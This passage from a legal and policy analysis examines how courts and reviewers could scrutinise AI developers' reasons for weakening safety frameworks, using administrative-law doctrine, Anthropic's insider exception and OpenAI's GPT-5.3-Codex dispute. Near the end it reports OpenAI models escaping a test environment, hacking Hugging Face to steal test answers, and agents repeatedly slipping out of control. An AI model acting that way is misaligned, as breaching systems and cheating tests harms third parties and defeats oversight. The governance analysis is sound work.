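Hammond and Elliott disagree about how lower courts apply *Baltimore Gas*. Hammond finds that most cite it as a formality and then go through the challenger's arguments one by one. Some refuse the extra deference. In 2017 the Tenth Circuit withheld it from the Bureau of Land Management because the Bureau had borrowed its economic analysis from other agencies and was not relying on its own expertise. But Hammond also cites a 2023 decision in which a trial court gave the Army Corps of Engineers "extreme deference" on its choice of models, without showing how the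 Corps had answered the EPA's concerns. Elliott accepts that rubber-stamping seems less common than it was in the 1980s. Both argue from examples, so it is hard to say how often courts fail to examine an agency's reasoning.

Translating technical evidence into plain language could be especially useful for frontier AI. A reviewer with confidential access could publish a plain account of whether a developer's evidence supported its reasons, without revealing how to steal a model. But readers would have to trust the reviewer, because they could not check the account against the confidential evidence.

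### Loper Bright and Seven County

The Supreme Court has since reduced deference on legal questions while reaffirming it on technical ones. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. Judges may still give an agency's view "respect", but that view does not bind them.

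*Baltimore Gas* survived the end of *Chevron* because it concerns deference to an agency's technical judgment rather than to its reading of a statute. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the Court's statement that the Administrative Procedure Act "does mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential". The law professor Aaron Nielson argues that the science charade is now more tempting because an agency gains more by calling a decision technical. This account of his argument comes from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that welcomes his view.

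The same division would help in reviewing a developer's justification. Whether a revision counts as a "material modification" under California's statute depends mainly on what those words mean. A California court would follow state law, but it would be strange for it to defer to a company on the meaning of a statute when federal judges no longer defer to federal agencies on such questions.

A developer's reading of its own framework is closer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Justice Kagan wrote in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in a passage Hammond quotes, that an agency can expect deference on such a reading only if the reading draws on its substantive expertise. Anthropic's July 2026 clarification of "dramatic acceleration" would meet this test only in part. Measuring how fast AI research is moving takes expertise, but deciding whether the phrase covers steady progress that would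 have been much slower without AI is mostly a matter of interpreting the promise's wording.

The Court returned to technical deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's environmental study covered the line in detail but did not closely examine the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line would make possible. The D.C. Circuit found the study inadequate and cancelled the approval.

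The justices reversed 8–0 on May 29, 2025. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of environmental studies and should not "micromanage" choices that fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The law firm Fredrikson notes that he repeated the phrase "most deferential", reviving a principle that, according to Hammond, the Court had not invoked since 1989. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result without deferring. They reasoned that the Board did not need to study the drilling and refining further because it could not lawfully have taken them into account.

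In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a Columbia Law School commentary, Jessica Wentz argues that the change may be smaller than it sounds. Kavanaugh said the question was "not close", so the case did not test how far the deference goes. A court must still ask whether the agency's final decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". But Wentz notes that the majority deferred to agencies on almost every choice in an environmental study, including which effects count as significant.

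Anthropic would benefit greatly from such a rule because its case for the footnote depends on the claim that certain insiders do not "significantly" affect the risk. It could also point out that NEPA, like California's duty to publish a justification, requires a document rather than a particular result. But Kavanaugh was describing choices that Congress had left to a public agency.

### How much the standard changes results

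If courts applied these standards as written, agencies should win more often under the more deferential ones. The evidence on whether they do is weak and mostly concerns *Chevron*, which covered legal questions. No study described here isolates the effect of *Baltimore Gas*.

Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, describes an earlier study in which Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott read and coded about 2,500 appeals court decisions by hand. Courts affirmed agencies in 55% of cases in 1965, 61% in 1975, 76% in 1984 and 81% in 1985, the first full year after *Chevron*. The rate had fallen back to 76% by 1988. Most of the rise therefore came too early for *Chevron* to explain it.

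Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker coded 1,327 appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 and found that agencies won 71% of the time. They won about 20 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it applied *Skidmore*, a weaker standard. The doctrine may not have caused this large gap, because judges have some choice about which standard to cite and may have cited *Chevron* mainly when they already agreed with the agency. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer avoided this problem by studying every Supreme Court decision on an agency's reading of a statute over about two decades. The justices applied no formal deference test in more than half of these cases, and agencies won 69% of the full set.

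Stiglitz wanted a sample that did not depend on what judges cited. He started with about 465,000 appeals court decisions and 26,000 Supreme Court decisions since 1875, and trained language models to find those that involved an agency's interpretation of a statute. That left roughly 28,000 cases. He then compared results before and after two shifts toward deference, one beginning in 1937 and the other with *Chevron*. He used windows of five to forty years, and some comparisons covered only changes in how the same judge voted or how the same agency fared.

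He found no consistent link between the standard and agencies' success. Agencies won about 60% of their cases in the appeals courts in all three periods. For *Chevron*, all but one of his appeals court estimates ruled out an effect of five percentage points, about the difference a litigant could expect from a random move to another circuit. The Supreme Court results are harder to interpret because the justices choose their cases.

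One objection is that agencies may respond to deference by taking bolder positions, which would keep their win rate flat even if the standard of review mattered. Stiglitz's theoretical model suggests that bolder positions would offset only part of the advantage, so the win rate should still rise somewhat. He cannot rule out every other explanation, such as changes in the statutes or in politics. Win rates also don't measure how much more carefully an agency prepares its case because it expects review.

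Stiglitz suspects that courts' capacity matters more than their doctrine. Judges have no time to decide most agency cases afresh, so they tend to defer regardless of the rule. In the few cases they care about, the rules are flexible enough for them to reach the result they want. If he is right, anyone designing a review of AI developers should consider staff and time as much as the wording of the standard. A reviewer with two analysts and two weeks would accept most of what the company says, even if its mandate is to decide from scratch.

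### Which grounds a developer can claim

Courts defer to agencies for several reasons at once, and a private developer shares only some of them.

Anthropic's best claim to deference is its expertise. It trains its models, tests them and watches how people try to misuse them, and few outsiders can match that knowledge. But the claim covers only what the company knows. It may be the leading authority on jailbreaks of its own models and still know less than the police about how criminals compromise employees. A reviewer should ask whose expertise is involved, as in the Tenth Circuit case, and also whether the company's specialists agreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its members' doubts, but Anthropic's change log doesn't record what its security staff thought.

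Expertise is also a weaker reason for deference if the experts can explain their reasoning. A developer's specialists presumably have to persuade executives and lawyers who lack their training, and they could show a reviewer the same material. The reviewer might still be reluctant to overrule them, but it would not have to take their conclusions on trust.

A developer has no authority delegated by a legislature and cannot give itself any. O'Connor left it to Congress, the agencies Congress had empowered, the states and ultimately the public to decide how far to rely on nuclear power. In a 1999 decision quoted in *Deference to Agency Expertise in Statutory Interpretation* (Nachmany, 2024), Judge Laurence Silberman explained that generalist judges must defer on economics because they were reviewing "a reasonable judgment by an agency acting pursuant to congressionally delegated authority".

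California and New York have told developers to write their own frameworks, which a company might argue is a kind of delegation, but it is a limited one. Letting a company choose its precautions does not oblige anyone to accept its view of how much danger the public should bear. A legislature could make a developer's judgment binding on some questions, but neither state's justification clause does so.

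Even an agency can lose when it makes a value judgment that a court thinks Congress did not assign to it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down a federal analysis of how lobster fishing harms endangered right whales because the fisheries agency had made assumptions that favored the whales where data were missing. The court said it was not for a scientific consultant "to pick whales over people". Hammond thinks the court was badly wrong, because Congress expects agencies to fill such gaps with a mixture of science and policy. Neither view supports deference to a developer's value judgments, since Congress has not asked developers to fill such gaps.

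A developer also has a financial interest in the decision. The Commission did not sell electricity, whereas Anthropic sells access to the models it assesses. O'Connor did not mention that the Commission had no such interest, perhaps because she could take it for granted. Public officials have biases too, as when one testified that his own disposal program would succeed, but profiting directly from a decision is a stronger reason for caution. Courts do not defer to an expert witness hired by one side, however eminent. They check the expert's qualifications and let the other side cross-examine. A developer's technical staff are in a similar position. It would help if the company gave the final decision to people with no stake in the release, but they would still depend on evidence from employees.

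A developer could provide a partly open record. By 1983 the Commission had held years of hearings, and its critics could read the staff reports behind the zero-release assumption. Anthropic published the new wording and a short argument. It could give a reviewer its threat models, security tests and staff numbers in confidence. That would show the reviewer whether the company had done the work, but critics could not search the material for mistakes, as NRDC could with the staff reports. The more of the record that stays closed, the less a reviewer should defer, because nobody with an opposing interest has tested the closed material.

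A developer can also make cautious assumptions, and Anthropic has a respectable argument that it did. It activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. It could say that the insider exception, like the zero in Table S-3, was one lenient item in a cautious package.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the zero-release assumption did not determine how anyone would bury waste, whereas the footnote set the level of protection. Second, the Commission's overestimate and underestimate both concerned radioactive material escaping from the same repository, so one could offset the other. Anthropic was cautious about whether the model was dangerous but lenient about who might steal it, so if the model turned out to be dangerous, activating the standard early would not stop the insiders it no longer covered.

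## What the developer knows and the reviewer does not

An expertise gap can lead a reviewer to misjudge a developer's reasons because the reviewer cannot understand the evidence. The developer's informational advantage can do the same because the reviewer never sees what the developer knows about its models and its own motives. People often confuse the two problems because both leave the reviewer relying on the developer's word, but they need different remedies.

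### Matching the remedy to the problem

In May 2025 Anthropic said that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing its model weights. The company's access logs would be relevant evidence for that claim, but a judge who was given them probably could not interpret them, and a security engineer who could interpret them would not find them in the published change log.

The judge could hire technical staff or consult outside experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that specialists in testing, security and governance form a consortium where no single firm has all the skills. The engineer needs a right to see internal files, or the company needs a duty to disclose what it knows, because hiring more engineers would not reveal how many people could access the weights. A burden of proof would also help, because it determines who loses if the evidence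 is missing.

Outside experts help most if they have no stake in the result. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, notes that scientists insist on disinterested reviewers, while the law often leaves the review to the parties in a dispute. She warns that this leads to poor decisions, partly because courts and agencies sometimes lack the scientific competence to judge the disputes. A reviewer that cannot understand the evidence may also be unable to tell which side's expert to believe.

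Reviewers of frontier AI usually have both problems. As Brundage and colleagues point out, many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and also take expertise to interpret. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, which rarely show how a company ran a test or whether it softened or withheld bad results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including in safety and security practices and testing before release.

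Sometimes the developer does not know the answer either. For example, there may be nobody who knows whether a new model could really help an amateur make a weapon. Full access would not settle that question, but it would show the reviewer that the developer was guessing.

### How a developer can shape its own review

A developer decides which tests to run, when to stop testing and which results to report, so it can give a misleading picture without reporting anything false. For example, it might thoroughly test whether outsiders can break into its systems but never test whether an employee can copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues say that when developers let outsiders see confidential material, they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

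A developer can announce a change too late for anyone to object, as Anthropic arguably did in May 2025. It can also reach a reviewer before the reviewer has formed its own view of the problem.

The best numbers on early influence come from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. Before EPA published a proposed rule, it had logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Its formal requests for information accounted for another 86 written communications with industry.

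EPA had good reason to talk to industry, which knew how the factories worked. Wagner and colleagues quote an interview in which an official said that without industry's early help the agency would write ridiculous rules because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Companies also understood how useful it was to get involved early. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, full of technical data, and submitting it before EPA had really started work.

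The imbalance continued once EPA invited public comments. Industry commented on every rule and filed 81% of the comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. The more comments industry filed, the more weakening changes EPA made.

These figures do not prove that industry got its way improperly. Some of its objections were presumably correct, and the researchers could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The students who classified the changes also had low agreement on some categories. But the count of contacts does not depend on those judgments, and it is extremely lopsided. EPA also had a reputation for resisting cruder industry influence, such as gifts and promises of jobs. The courts seldom provided a check, since challengers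 asked them to review only 8% of the 90 rules, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

A frontier developer could easily have more influence than these companies had, because a reviewer examining one company's confidential security files might hear from nobody else. EPA, by contrast, could compare what many factories told it, and outsiders could read and comment on the proposed rule.

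The volume of material can have a similar effect. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses "information capture" to mean using excessive information to gain control of a decision. EPA must consider everything that anyone submits, and there is no limit on how much they can send. As the material grows longer and more technical, groups with little money drop out. The agency then loses the critics who would have picked out the important issues, and its staff face a one-sided file and a threat of litigation from the side that compiled it. This can happen even if the officials are determined to resist, and even if the company is not trying to overwhelm them.

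Wagner blames "filter failure". Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, so lawyers have to decide what matters, but people who write to an agency have no such limit. A reviewer of AI developers could limit the length of what they submit. Anthropic's published explanation in May 2025 was, if anything, too short, but a company that publishes only a paragraph can still give its reviewer thousands of confidential pages a week before a release.

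A developer can also present a value judgment as a technical result. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, described government agencies doing this and called it the "science charade". Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, quotes her as saying that agencies exaggerate the role of science "to avoid accountability for the underlying policy decisions". Conrad, though a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, ranked her article among the most significant of the decade in its field.

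Value judgments can be hard to spot inside a technical method. McGarity and Wagner give examples from the models EPA uses to predict harm. When data are scarce, modelers may assume that a carcinogen's risk rises in a straight line with the dose, partly because that is the cautious choice. They may also have to decide how much risk of exceeding a limit to tolerate. A reader who sees only the final number could mistake it for a measurement. Likewise, a developer might report that a model "passed" a test of whether it could help someone make a weapon, when the pass mark depended on how much help the company was willing to allow. A reviewer should ask who set the pass mark, whether they set it before seeing the results, and whether the model would have passed a stricter one.

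### What a costly explanation can reveal

A reviewer may learn something from a thorough justification even if it cannot follow the argument. A standard criticism of hard-look review is that judges cannot understand agencies' technical explanations and that writing them is expensive. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, argues that the expense makes the explanations informative. An agency would not spend months defending a rule it cared little about, so a thorough explanation is evidence that the agency values the rule highly.

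He illustrates this with a workplace safety rule that is equally likely to save any number of lives from zero to 20. The agency knows the true number and thinks the rule worthwhile if it saves at least 12. The court does not know the number and would uphold the rule only if it expected at least 18. If the agency adopts the rule, the court can infer that it will save between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, which is too few. Now suppose the agency also puts as much effort into its explanation as it would put into saving four lives. The court can infer that the rule will save at least 16 lives, since otherwise the effort would not have been worthwhile. The average is then 18, so the court upholds the rule even though it has not understood the explanation.

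Stephenson assumes that judges are this ignorant, though he does not believe it, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of the effort behind it. He also admits that judges do not describe their work this way, though they sometimes comment on the effort behind a decision. In *Baltimore Gas*, for instance, the Supreme Court called the "sheer volume" of the Commission's proceedings impressive.

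The theory may also help explain why Stiglitz found that agencies' success in court hardly varied with the standard of review. Agencies that expect a strict court can drop their weaker rules and defend the others more thoroughly, so they won't necessarily lose more often.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to weaken a safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound change is worth 10 to the developer and an unsound one 6. The reviewer cannot tell them apart, but it will approve any change that comes with a sufficiently thorough explanation, which costs the developer 7 to produce. The table gives the developer's net gain, first in this case and then in two where the screening fails.

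| Case | Sound change | Unsound change | Which change the developer pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation costs 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 6 − 7 = −1 | Only the sound one |
| AI drafting cuts the cost to 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Both |
| Explanation costs 7, but the unsound change is worth 10 and the sound one 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Only the unsound one |

In the first case the requirement works but is wasteful, because the developer spends 7 to get a sound change worth 10. If the explanation cost more than 10, the developer would pursue neither change. Critics of hard-look review complain that it deters agencies from making rules, and Stephenson replies that its purpose may be to deter the less valuable ones.

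AI drafting undermines the assumption that a reviewer can see how much effort went into an explanation. In 2006, Stephenson thought a judge could distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from a file "slapped together in a couple of days by some interns". A language model can now produce a file that looks like skilled work in much less time. Stephenson also suggested that an agency that had not done its research would have to work harder to produce a convincing file. AI probably reduces that extra work too, since it can write fluently about analysis that nobody did.

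His theory accounts for this, because courts notice when an agency gets better at writing explanations and demand more, so the agency gains no lasting advantage. In the example, the reviewer could make the justification take as much effort as before by asking for three and a half times as much material. But it would then have three and a half times as much to read, which is the problem Wagner describes. And if a model can write the thousandth page with as little effort as the first, no length requirement will restore the original effort.

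A reviewer would do better to require things that still demand a lot from the developer and are easy to interpret. It could ask for a new experiment by outside testers, or a day to question the engineers who run the security systems. It could also make the developer keep the old safeguard until the review is over. AI will make some of these requirements easier to meet too, so the reviewer would have to revise them from time to time.

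The third case is worse, because the requirement blocks the sound change and allows the unsound one. Stephenson assumes that the more an agency wants a rule, the more likely a court that knew the facts would be to approve of it. The agency can also have some selfish or political motives, as long as it shares some of the court's goals. The theory fails if the agency cares only about things the court considers irrelevant.

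A developer's interests could also conflict with the reviewer's. Keeping hundreds of engineers away from the model weights slows the company down, so removing that safeguard might be worth more to the company than removing one that does nothing, and it would be more dangerous. A valuable product launch would also justify almost any spending on paperwork. Reviewers outside the company will find it hard to tell how often this happens, so they should not give a developer credit for effort alone. A very thorough file shows that the company badly wants the change, but the reviewer still has to find out why.

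### Why more reviewers may not help

Appointing several reviewers works well when one might miss a flaw, provided that each of them can find it and they make their mistakes independently. For example, if each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching a flaw that appears in the evidence, five of them would all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so at least one would catch it about 92% of the time.

Now suppose all five work from the same file, which the developer assembled, and the flaw appears in that file in only 30% of cases. In the other 70% nobody can find it. The chance of catching it falls to 30% of 92%, or about 28%. More reviewers barely help, as these illustrative figures show:

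| Chance that the flaw appears in the file | One reviewer | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 28% | 30% |
| 60% | 24% | 55% | 60% |
| 100% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

One reviewer with a complete file is more likely to catch the flaw than ten with the poor one. With five reviewers, doubling the chance that the flaw appears in the file doubles the chance that they catch it. Adding five more reviewers instead raises that chance by only about two percentage points.

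Even the 92% is optimistic, because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things and may all accept the same mistaken assumption from the developer. A second reviewer is more useful if it gathers different evidence. For example, one might interview staff while the other tests the security systems.

A long list of outside reviewers can therefore be misleading. If a developer says that five organizations examined its reasons, all five may have seen only material that the developer selected.

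### Getting evidence the developer did not select

A reviewer can ask for a summary and the raw data, including results from every test the developer ran or abandoned. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. Agreeing on the tests and pass marks before anyone knows the results would also stop the developer from picking the most flattering ones.

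Raw data can overwhelm a reviewer as easily as prose can. One solution is to limit the length of the developer's argument but not the evidence behind it. The developer would have to state its case in, say, ten pages and identify the data supporting each claim. The reviewer could then check a random sample of the claims instead of reading everything.

Interviews with staff can reveal things that nobody wrote down. In Anthropic's case, a reviewer could have asked why the company made the change in May and whether its security team objected. The reviewer should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Employees may still worry about their jobs, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues favor clear legal protection for whistleblowers. They also favor protecting outside researchers who test AI models, since they can produce evidence without waiting for the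 developer.

If a developer still withholds something important, the reviewer can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case. If Anthropic had refused to disclose how many employees its exception covered, a reviewer could have assumed that the number was large, because a company with a small number would have had a good reason to disclose it.

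This rule should cover tests that a competent developer would have run, as well as existing evidence. Otherwise, a developer could protect itself by never running a test that might go badly. The reviewer should say in advance what it expects to see, or it could find something missing from any file. A developer may also have good security reasons for keeping material confidential, so the reviewer should offer a safe way to see it before assuming it is unfavorable. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

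Even with good access, a reviewer may hear only the developer's side. Wagner proposes addressing the same problem at agencies by appointing advocates for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented. For AI, a reviewer could appoint a specialist to examine the confidential file and argue against the change. Wagner would also have courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had participated vigorously in its decision. She also suggests setting the dominant companies against one another. A rival AI developer's engineers would have the expertise to spot a weak argument, though they might go easy on it if their own company wanted to drop the same safeguard.

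These proposals are mostly untested for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by a developer were not yet feasible. Several of these researchers work for organizations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more audits.

AI tools could help reviewers keep up. Sorting the court decisions in Stiglitz's study would have taken people years without language models. A reviewer could use similar tools to search a developer's file for contradictions, or to compare a new justification with everything the company had said before. The reviewer could also ask to run its own searches on the internal logs that Anthropic plans to search with AI.

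Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share directly. This could reduce both the expertise gap and the developer's informational advantage, since the reviewer would get a readable account of evidence it could not otherwise see. But the developer could still leave things out of what it gives the tool, and the tool might make mistakes the reviewer could not detect, especially if the developer had built it. The reviewer should therefore choose the tool and have someone with full access compare a sample of its summaries with the originals.

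## Courts

A US court can order a developer to hand over internal documents and make its engineers answer questions under oath. But nobody can ask a court just to decide whether a developer had good reasons for weakening its safety framework. Because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover private companies, a judge would consider the justification only as evidence in another claim, such as that the company broke its own framework, misled its customers or injured someone.

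A weak justification is much less of a legal risk for a developer than for a federal agency. NHTSA lost the seatbelt case because its reasons had gaps. A plaintiff suing a developer has to prove that the company broke a legal duty, and giving a poor reason usually doesn't break one.

California's courts sometimes check private decisions for arbitrariness. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), the state's supreme court held that an insurer with enough power over a doctor's livelihood could not drop him from its list of approved doctors without a fair procedure. But this rule protects people whom a powerful private body shuts out of their work. A court would have to extend it well beyond such cases to help members of the public who object to a weaker safeguard.

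A legislature could give courts a more direct role by requiring an agency to approve changes to frameworks. Judges could then apply hard-look review to the agency's approval.

### Enforcing SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million. The bill's vetoed predecessor was much harsher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

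Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. An employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but that case would be about how the company treated the employee.

The attorney general would have to prove a violation on the balance of probabilities, and the statute does not require the judge to defer to the developer. But a false statement does not count as a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a judge could decide that a justification was wrong and still excuse it. This defense does not cover breaking the framework itself.

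A court would judge the developer by the wording in force at the time. If SB 53 had covered Anthropic's policy in May 2025, the attorney general could have investigated whether the company had breached the old insider standard before changing the footnote. After the change took effect, the old standard would no longer have bound the company, however poor its reasons for dropping it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

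The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 depended on how the developer's safety framework was interpreted. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said this classification triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

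OpenAI had addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

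Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary that predates the dispute, interpreted the document much as the Midas Project did, but qualified that interpretation with "probably". This suggests that the broader reading was the natural one, though others were possible.

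The outcome of a lawsuit would depend heavily on which reading the judge accepted. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the framework required these safeguards, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that they were in place.

If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark. Its own report contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was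 still making new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It classified the model as High because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it left out the extra safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. A judge might reasonably ask why uncertainty led to caution in the first decision but not the second.

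The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Who decides what a framework means

OpenAI would presumably like the deference that federal courts sometimes give an agency's reading of its own regulations, but the Supreme Court restricted that deference even for agencies in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted backdated disability benefits, and his claim depended on the meaning of "relevant" in a government rule. The Court kept the practice of deferring by five votes to four.

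Justice Kagan wrote that a judge must first try to work out the text's meaning with all the usual tools of interpretation, and may defer to the agency only if the text is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its fair and considered judgment. The last requirement rules out readings adopted for convenience in a lawsuit and readings that unfairly surprise people who relied on the old understanding.

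OpenAI's reading would meet some of these conditions. The company published it in an official document before the Midas Project made its allegation. It is also plausible that a model needs long-range autonomy to do serious damage on its own. But the wording would not count as ambiguous just because OpenAI said it was, and technical expertise would be little help in interpreting it, as with Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration". A judge could well see the reading as self-serving, because OpenAI announced it in the same document that announced the first model to which it mattered.

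Private law offers developers even less deference. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. Employee benefit plans are a closer comparison, since the company that runs a plan often interprets it too. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court said judges should interpret a plan for themselves unless it gives its administrator discretion to do so. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), it added that judges should consider the conflict of interest that arises when an administrator both decides claims and pays them.

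A developer might copy these plans by writing into its framework that it has the final say on what the framework means. A court should resist this under SB 53, because a company that can redefine its duties after the event is not really bound by them. OpenAI's better argument would be that it is unfair for a state to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. That argument deserves some weight, but less when the company wrote the rule.

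The same safeguard came up again in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said this showed clear long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

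Johnston and others also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. The threshold refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. A court would have to decide what the phrase means and how severe the flaws were.

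### Consumer protection

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, relying mainly on older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because a claim under the unfair competition law can incorporate violations of other statutes.

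California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

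To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but it need not prove intent to deceive. For public nuisance, it must show that the testing interfered substantially and unreasonably with rights the public shares. A judge decides both claims without deferring to the company, and can weigh risks against benefits to some extent when deciding whether the interference was unreasonable. The state is asking for an injunction, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation. That amount is far below SB 53's cap, but 400 violations would total $1 million, and courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled.

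Other consumer-protection authorities are pursuing AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broader investigation. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material, according to an Axios report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

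The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices if it shows a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere did not outweigh. Applying that test comes fairly close to judging whether the developer's decision was a good one. If the FTC ruled against a developer in its own tribunal, an appeals court would defer to the FTC rather than the developer, accepting the FTC's findings of fact as long as the evidence supported them.

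Deception law mostly applies when a company's conduct doesn't match its statements. A company can avoid a mismatch by promising less, so openly dropping a safeguard is legally less risky than quietly breaking a promise. A court might also treat phrases such as "strive to avoid" as aspirations that nobody could reasonably rely on.

### Private suits

Private plaintiffs can sue when a developer's decision has harmed them. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. LASST also cites a law in force since January 2026 that bars defendants from arguing that their AI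 caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

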